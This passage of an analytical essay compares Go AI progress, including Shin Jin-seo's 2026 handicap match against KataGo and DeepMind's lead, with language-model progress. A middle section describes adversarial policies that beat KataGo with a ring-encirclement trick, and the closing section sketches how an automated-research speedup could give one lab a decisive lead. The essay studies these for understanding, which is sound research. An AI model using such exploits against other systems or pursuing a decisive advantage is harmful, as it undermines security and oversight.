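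Shin had five hours a game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The only published description of KataGo's hardware for the match, in DoNews' software-written news brief *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, lists four RTX 3090 graphics cards.

Morse says KataGo also played without its handicap mode. KataGo normally learns from games between equally strong copies of itself. For the handicap mode, its developers trained it on games in which one copy could search more than the other, so the stronger side learned to try moves that a weaker opponent would probably mishandle. Without this mode, KataGo was less aggressive than a program giving two stones should be.

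The sponsors hope to hold a match every year. In the next one, they may turn on KataGo's handicap mode and let it compute during its opponent's turns. Shin told 이데일리 in *"AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026) that he also wants the terms to be less favourable to him next time.

### What two stones are worth

In an even game, Black moves first and White receives about seven points, called komi, as compensation. In a two-stone game, Black places two stones before White's first move, and White receives only half a point. This puts Black about a move and a half ahead.

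A full move at the start is worth about 14 points, so a move and a half should be worth about 21. The estimates for this match were a little lower. 羊城晚报 put Shin's starting lead at about 17 points, and 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) put it at 18.5, with a 99% chance of winning. Such percentages assume that both sides are equally strong, so this one does not forecast a human's chances against KataGo.

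If Shin started 18.5 points ahead, KataGo gained 14 points in the second game and seven in the third. With the same losses from an even start, Shin would have lost both games. But Shin gave up some of those points on purpose to keep the position simple, which a player can do safely only with a lead. The losses therefore exaggerate Shin's mistakes and don't reliably show how an even game would have gone.

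Taken at face value, the match suggests that KataGo was about a stone and a half stronger than Shin under these conditions, or slightly less, but three games leave a lot of uncertainty. If KataGo had an 80% chance of winning each game, Shin would win at least two of the three about 10% of the time. If KataGo had a 90% chance, as FineArt seems to have against professionals, that falls to about 3%. Shin's exceptional strength, the long time limit and KataGo's settings may explain why Shin did better than other professionals do against FineArt.

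A stone and a half is also less than DeepMind's results would suggest. They put AlphaGo Master about four stones above Lee Sedol, and KataGo is probably stronger than Master. Shin may be much stronger than Lee was in 2016, because professionals have since spent years studying with programs, and this could explain part of the difference. The four-stone figure may also be too high, because it is based partly on handicap games between AlphaGo versions.

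### Large Elo leads and small margins

If a stone is worth 200 to 373 Elo points, as it was between AlphaGo's versions, a gap of a stone and a half would be worth 300 to 560 points. KataGo would then win roughly 85–96% of games without a handicap against Shin under the same conditions, and presumably more with extra time and hardware.

A stone is worth more Elo points at higher levels because stronger players are more consistent. Suppose one player is better than another by an average of seven points on the board. If the final margin has a standard deviation of 20 points, the better player wins about 64% of games, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. If the standard deviation is only five points, the same seven-point advantage wins 92% of games, and the lead is over 400 Elo points.

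KataGo's main developer, David Wu, took this reasoning to an extreme in the forum thread *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines*. He imagined four nearly perfect players who lose an average of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 points a game through tiny errors, with little variation. If the game is balanced almost exactly between a half-point win and a half-point loss, each player beats the next more than 90% of the time. The best player is then rated over 1,100 Elo points above the worst, though it is only about a third of a point better per game.

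moha, another participant, objected that the four players would have almost the same rating if they also faced many other kinds of opponent, because such small errors would seldom change the result. Wu accepted that the model was crude but thought that real Go might work this way near perfect play, with small advantages building up until they decided the last point. Elo ratings therefore cannot show how much room for improvement is left in Go.

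Nobody knows what perfect play looks like on a full-size board. Morse thinks KataGo is within one stone of it, or about 14 points, and perhaps within seven points. The best programs can barely beat one another, and when KataGo plays itself, most of the errors are fractions of a point. This is some evidence that they are close to perfect play, but programs trained in similar ways may share mistakes that none of them has learned to exploit.

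A stricter test is to play against an exact solver, which works out the correct result of a position. In *Analysing KataGo* (2024), KataGo succeeded in 90.8% of its matches against one. It therefore made decisive mistakes even in positions simple enough to solve, though this result can't be converted into points on a full board.

Human errors seem to be frequent but small. In a blog post, Leech pointed out that AlphaGo Zero's network predicts only about half of professionals' moves, and argued from this that even the best humans play suboptimal moves at least half the time. This doesn't quite follow, since two different moves can be equally good, and Leech acknowledged that treating a game as a set of independent moves is also a problem. But even if most of Shin's moves in the third game were slightly wrong, he lost only seven points over about 110 moves, an average of 0.06 points per move.

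These estimates count against the narrow-band argument as a claim about the whole scale of skill. If KataGo is a stone and a half above Shin and perfect play is one stone above KataGo, the best human is only two and a half stones below perfect play. The range from beginner to champion is about 38 stones, so it would cover more than 90% of the distance from beginner to perfect play.

However, the margin is small partly because Go limits how far a program can surpass the best humans. No program can be ten stones better than a player who is less than three stones from perfect play. In a field where the best humans are much further from the limit, a machine could surpass them by much more, and the margin in Go is little evidence of how much.

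### Strategies that beat superhuman programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang and colleagues found a serious weakness in KataGo that ordinary games had not revealed. They trained an adversary, a program that learned to beat KataGo by playing against a fixed copy of it. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the adversary.

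The adversary's main strategy was to let KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surround the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The adversary could still win when KataGo made ten million passes of its search per move, so extra search was not a complete defence. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

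Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can represent this cycle, because each player would have to be rated above the one it beats. Ratings work well for ordinary opponents but can fail to reflect a weakness that only an unusual opponent exploits.

KataGo's developers then added positions from these attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that this helped but did not solve the problem. After further training, an earlier adversary won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which used 4,096 visits a move. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from this new attack. The researchers then trained another adversary, which used a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits a move. These win rates are well below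 the original 97%, but a human could easily have handled the positions in which KataGo failed.

According to Morse, the obvious versions of the trick no longer worked by August 2026, and Shin had not used them. Morse was talking about people who try the known trick, so this does not show that KataGo would withstand a newly trained adversary. Morse also expected that many other weaknesses remained, most of them harder for people to understand.

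Despite these attacks, KataGo is still superhuman in the usual sense in Go, which is that it reliably beats the best humans in ordinary even games. The attacks do show that it did not judge every position at least as well as a competent human. That weakness would matter more in any use where an opponent can search for flaws and exploit them repeatedly, because a program's average strength is then a poor guide to how often it will fail.

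After AlphaGo lost a game to Lee, Yudkowsky called it "superhuman with bugs", a description that fits KataGo well. More than six years after that loss, a human could still beat a superhuman program without a handicap, although another program had to find the method first.

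## How long DeepMind's lead lasted, and whether later AI progress has looked like Go

AlphaGo is a warning about a decisive strategic advantage only if one lab can get far ahead of the rest and general AI will advance the way Go programs did. Computer Go tests the first condition, because other companies immediately tried to match DeepMind.

### Fine Art and DeepZenGo

On 28 January 2016, the day after DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui, a vice-president of the Chinese internet company Tencent asked an engineer, Liu Yongsheng, whether he could build a Go program. Liu knew little about the subject. According to Synced (2017), a technology news site, his team had a first version on 4 March, which played at about 5 kyu. By the end of June the program, later named Fine Art, had passed amateur 6 dan, and on 23 August it beat a professional for the first time. In November it won one game and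 lost one against Ke Jie, then beat Park Junghwan, South Korea's top player, 5–1. From mid-February 2017 it won about 90% of its online games against national and world champions.

Earlier programs took about six years to improve from 5 kyu to 6 dan on KGS. Fine Art improved by roughly the same amount in under four months, though its ranks may not match those on KGS.

Liu told Synced that Fine Art's design more or less followed DeepMind's *Nature* paper, with some new ways of generating training data. His team had 13 people, about as many as DeepMind's. The version that ran on many machines used less hardware than DeepMind had reported, and a smaller version was nearly as strong. Unlike most rivals, Tencent also owned a Go server, Fox Go, where professionals played Fine Art and helped the team find the program's weaknesses.

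Zen's developers were catching up too. Their new program, DeepZenGo, lost a match 2–1 to the veteran Japanese champion Cho Chikun in November 2016. The following March, it played three leading professionals, beating Iyama Yuta and losing to Mi Yuting and Park, according to CWI's *World Go Championship 2017*. Fine Art beat DeepZenGo that month in the final of the UEC Cup, a Tokyo tournament for Go programs, and the American Go E-Journal described both programs as top professional level.

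Two rivals were playing at about the level of the best humans a year after AlphaGo beat Lee. But by then AlphaGo Master had already won its 60 online games, and DeepMind rated it 1,119 Elo points above the version that beat Lee, a gap that implies it would win more than 99% of games between them. Because AlphaGo was improving so quickly, a lead of about a year meant a very large difference in playing strength. Yudkowsky was right that one lab could pull far ahead of its competitors, at least for a while.

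### Copies of AlphaGo Zero

*Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) reports that attempts to copy the original AlphaGo made no progress because outsiders could not easily get hundreds of thousands of games by strong players. Fine Art shows that a large company with its own Go server did not have this problem. But getting the games was an obstacle for volunteers and academics until October 2017, when AlphaGo Zero made them unnecessary.

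Facebook began its own version, ELF OpenGo, early in 2018. On 2 May, *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018) announced that the program had won all 14 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. ELF OpenGo used a single GPU and 50 seconds a move, while the players had unlimited time. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) later reported a final score of 20–0.

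DeepMind had not published its code or its trained networks, and its papers left out several settings, including a constant that controls how much the search explores moves it has not yet tried, so Facebook had to find workable values by experiment. Facebook's main training run took 16 days on 2,000 GPUs, and Tian and colleagues judged the result arguably comparable to the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

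Another copy, Leela Zero, was trained by volunteers on their own GPUs. In April 2018 it was the strongest program anyone could download, but Facebook's ELF OpenGo beat it in 980 of 998 games, a gap of about 700 Elo points. Facebook then released its trained network, and Leela Zero's volunteers used it to generate some of their training games. By 2019 Wu found that Leela Zero's latest networks were much stronger than ELF, though the comparison favors Leela Zero because its final network was twice as deep. Still, ELF's 700-point lead disappeared within about a year because Facebook had shared its work. Wu's program, KataGo, passed ELF in 2019 with about a fiftieth of the training compute.

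### A lead of about a year

DeepMind tested AlphaGo against older programs such as Zen and Crazy Stone, but published no games against the rivals that followed. The length of its lead therefore has to be estimated from results against humans and the developers' own comparisons.

| DeepMind's result | Date | Closest rival result | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats Fan Hui | October 2015 | Fine Art beats a professional | August 2016 | 10 months |
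| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 | March 2016 | Fine Art beats Park Junghwan 5–1 | November 2016 | 8 months |
| AlphaGo Master wins 60 online games | January 2017 | Fine Art wins 30 of 34 games giving two stones | January 2018 | 12 months |
| DeepMind publishes AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | Facebook reports a comparable network | February 2019 | 16 months |

The second row probably understates the lead, because Park's online games were less of a test than Lee's five formal ones. Fine Art's 34 games in the third row come from the International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P* and include a win over Ke Jie. A two-stone handicap is worth about a stone and a half, and winning 88% of the games adds one or two stones. Fine Art was therefore two and a half to three and a half stones above the professionals it played, while by DeepMind's figures Master was about four stones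 above Lee. Fine Art may still have been slightly behind Master a year later. The last row uses the date Facebook published, not the date it finished training.

An estimated lead of about a year fits all four rows. DeepMind also had each version for some time before showing it, which would add a few months to the lead. Because DeepMind stopped competing, nobody knows how long it could have stayed ahead.

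Publication shortened DeepMind's lead, though nobody can say by how much. Liu's team started from almost nothing and had the *Nature* paper to follow. Facebook's project was openly an attempt to reproduce another DeepMind paper. But Facebook's darkforest had combined a move-predicting network with tree search before the *Nature* paper appeared, so rivals already had part of the design. Rivals also learned from AlphaGo's victory that a program of this kind could beat the best players, and they would have learned this even if DeepMind had kept its methods secret.

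This limits what Go can show about a decisive strategic advantage. A company that wanted one would not publish its methods within months, as DeepMind did, so DeepMind's one-year lead shows how long a lead lasts when the leader shares them.

### One method for several games

DeepMind's next programs addressed the objection that AlphaGo could only play Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (December 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi by the same procedure. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against the chess program Stockfish and eight of 100 against the shogi program Elmo. In Go, it took eight hours to reach the level AlphaGo Zero had reached in three days, but it used 5,000 TPUs to generate its training games.

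The size of the advance depended heavily on the game. The blog post *Truth From Zero?* (2017) put DeepMind's programs more than 1,500 Elo points above the best humans in Go and shogi, but less than 700 above them in chess. AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72, a lead of only 100 points. Chess programs had been gaining about 50 points a year, so this was at most two years of progress. Critics complained that DeepMind had given Stockfish too little memory and a fixed minute for every move, so the match may have overstated AlphaZero's lead.

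Christiano had asked Yudkowsky whether neural value networks produced a noticeable jump in chess, and this match suggests a small one. Frequent draws in chess hold rating gaps down, so the contrast with Go is slightly less sharp than it looks. Still, the contrast fits the neglect argument, since chess programmers had left much less room for improvement than Go programmers had.

AlphaZero still had to be given the rules of each game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that the AlphaGo programs relied on a perfect model of the game, which makes the method hard to apply directly where no such model exists. MuZero, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in December 2020, learned its own model. One part of its network turned the current position into an internal summary, another predicted how a move would change that summary and what reward would follow, and a third suggested moves and estimated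 who was winning. The search used these predictions instead of the rules to look ahead.

With this method MuZero could also learn Atari games. It still needed an enormous amount of play and a clear score to learn from. The same learning procedure worked across games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each one, as it had with AlphaZero, so a network trained on chess could not play Go.

### Yudkowsky's second thoughts

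The more general systems came from language models, which first learn by predicting human text, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples.

In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that events had gone even further in his direction than he had argued in the foom debate. He was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needs before it begins to generalise, and by how fast such systems improve with more compute. In 2008 he had expected fast gains to need recursive self-improvement, but by 2021 he could imagine a system somewhat exceeding human ability through scaling alone.

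He also drew a less alarming conclusion from this. If fast gains can come before self-improvement, AI might spend some time at levels that are interesting but not superintelligent before any foom begins. In another exchange that September, he separated two claims. He was confident that a capable enough AI will climb to superintelligence, but much less sure that scaling alone could bring large gains before then.

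The simplicity of these systems is evidence against Hanson's expectation that broad ability would need a great deal of detailed design. It gives less support to the idea that one developer would lead alone, because anyone who can afford the compute can easily copy a simple design that improves with compute. By the mid-2020s, several companies could afford it.

### Jumps in the broad measures

Gradualists argue that language models have improved through many releases from competing labs, with no jump like AlphaGo's in October 2015. Researchers have better data for testing this claim than they had for Go. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from dozens of tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

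The best candidate for a jump is OpenAI's o1 series, the first "reasoning" models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The record was 130 before o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and the full o1 reached 142.7 that December. The table applies AI Impacts' method with three rates of earlier progress, measuring both models' gains from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

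| Earlier trend | Points a year | o1-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record from GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 2.0 years | 3.7 years |
| Epoch's trend for models without reasoning | 6 | 0.9 years | 1.6 years |
| Epoch's trend for reasoning models | 14 | 0.2 years | 0.4 years |

Only the first rate was available at the time, and it is imprecise. GPT-4's score could plausibly be anywhere from 121 to 130, so that rate could be anything from zero to about seven points a year. The last rate is calculated partly from the models it is used to assess. On a line fitted to all the best models since April 2024, o1 was less than two months early. As with AlphaGo, the result depends on the choice of trend.

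By the definition used for Go, no release comes close to a ten-year discontinuity. If o1 was a jump at all, it was probably a jump of about one to four years, which overlaps with the lower estimates for AlphaGo. This supports Yudkowsky's view, because the jump happened on a broad measure in a field where several companies were spending billions.

Nothing similar appears afterwards. Of the releases from January 2025 to June 2026, OpenAI's o3 beat the previous record by the most, a margin equal to seven weeks of progress at 14 points a year. The record reached 162.5 in June 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A more recent summary by Globaia, a group that visualises scientific data, puts it at 174. The two versions of the index do not match exactly, but even if the whole rise came from one model, it would equal less than a year of progress at that rate.

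The ten-year threshold is very high for a field that moves this fast, and an advance could transform the economy and still fall far short of it. At 14 points a year, ten years of progress is 140 points, but only about 108 points separate the weakest model in Epoch's data from Claude Fable 5.

The data do show acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best score rose 90% faster from April 2024 than in the two years before. It also checked other measures and found a similar change in three out of four. The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks that gave models few attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that recent training had not focused on work of that kind. Acceleration is different from a sudden jump above the trend. It leaves people less time to respond, but they can see it in the data while it is happening.

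METR, which tests how well AI works on its own, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 managed about 6 hours in December 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 managed about 12 in February 2026. In its first study, METR found that this length doubled every seven months. At that rate, Opus 4.6 came about five months early, or about two months early at the more recent pace of one doubling every four months.

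Even those figures may be too high. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, but notes that the task length for 80% success used to rise in step with the length for 50% success and has now fallen behind. The gap may reflect noise in the latest measurements.

People can also experience a sudden change when no broad measure jumps. In *November Inflection* (2026), a programmer of almost four decades recalls writing a last line of code by hand in late 2025, and quotes the developer Simon Willison on small improvements that cross an invisible line and make much harder coding problems solvable. The essay gives most of the credit to Claude Opus 4.5. That model scored 150 on Epoch's index, the same as GPT-5, released three months earlier, and three points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released six days earlier. A small gain may have crossed a threshold of usefulness,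 or the broad index may have missed a larger gain in one skill. The second possibility is a reason not to rely on averages alone.

### The gaps between developers

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 held the longest lead of any model on Epoch's index. That lead lasted almost a year, from March 2023 to the end of February 2024, about as long as DeepMind's lead in Go. Leads have been shorter since. The record passed from one company to another nine times between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, and Globaia's later count is 12.

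The o1 models are a useful comparison with AlphaGo because OpenAI described their training only in outline. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, passed o1-mini's score with its R1 model in January 2025, four months after o1-mini appeared. Google passed the full o1 in a little over three months. Competitors evidently could catch up without a detailed paper like the one DeepMind published in *Nature*, although they knew that long reasoning worked and could study the finished models.

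The next table shows the best model from each of eight companies at the start of August 2026. It also gives the time from when the overall record first passed each model's score to when that model came out.

| Company | Best model | Released (2026) | Score | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June | 162.5 | Set the record |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 161.7 | Set the record |
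| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July | 157.3 | 4 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | August | 156.4 | 5 months |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 154.6 | 2 months |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | July | 154.4 | 8 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | July | 154.3 | 7 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | July | 153.9 | 7 months |

Moonshot and DeepSeek normally release their models' weights, the trained numbers needed to run a copy. By these figures, the best open-weight models are roughly four to eight months behind. Most scores are uncertain by two or three points, which is about two months of progress. The table covers only released models, so a lab's lead may be longer if its unreleased models are counted.

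Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, give one reason why gaps stay small. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and one, Thore Graepel, also worked on AlphaGo. They estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. The efficiency gains come more from many small changes than from breakthroughs. At that rate, a company four to eight months behind has about two to five times less effective compute than the leader. It can close that gap by spending more, at least if it can buy the chips.

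### Forecasts of faster progress

Whether the gaps stay small depends partly on how much of AI research becomes automated. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has moved its forecasts earlier several times in 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), director Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

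The group's next update moved its dates only slightly earlier, but the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from November 2026, moved them much earlier. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial, deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The group's original model relied on METR's task lengths, but the main evidence for the November dates is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

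These forecasts describe a fast takeoff, but not necessarily a discontinuous one, since no single release has to be far above the trend. Christiano's view allows for a fast takeoff without a discontinuity, and Yudkowsky's does not require a jump in the published record.

Rapid progress of this kind could still produce a decisive lead. Suppose the leading lab is five months ahead when its AI begins to do research ten times as fast as before, while its nearest rival continues at the old pace. After five months, the leader has made 50 months' worth of progress at the old pace and the rival has made five. The rival has now reached the point where the leader sped up and can speed up too, but the gap has grown from five months to 50. DeepMind's lead in Go could not grow this way, because a stronger Go program helped in designing the next one only by supplying better games to learn from.
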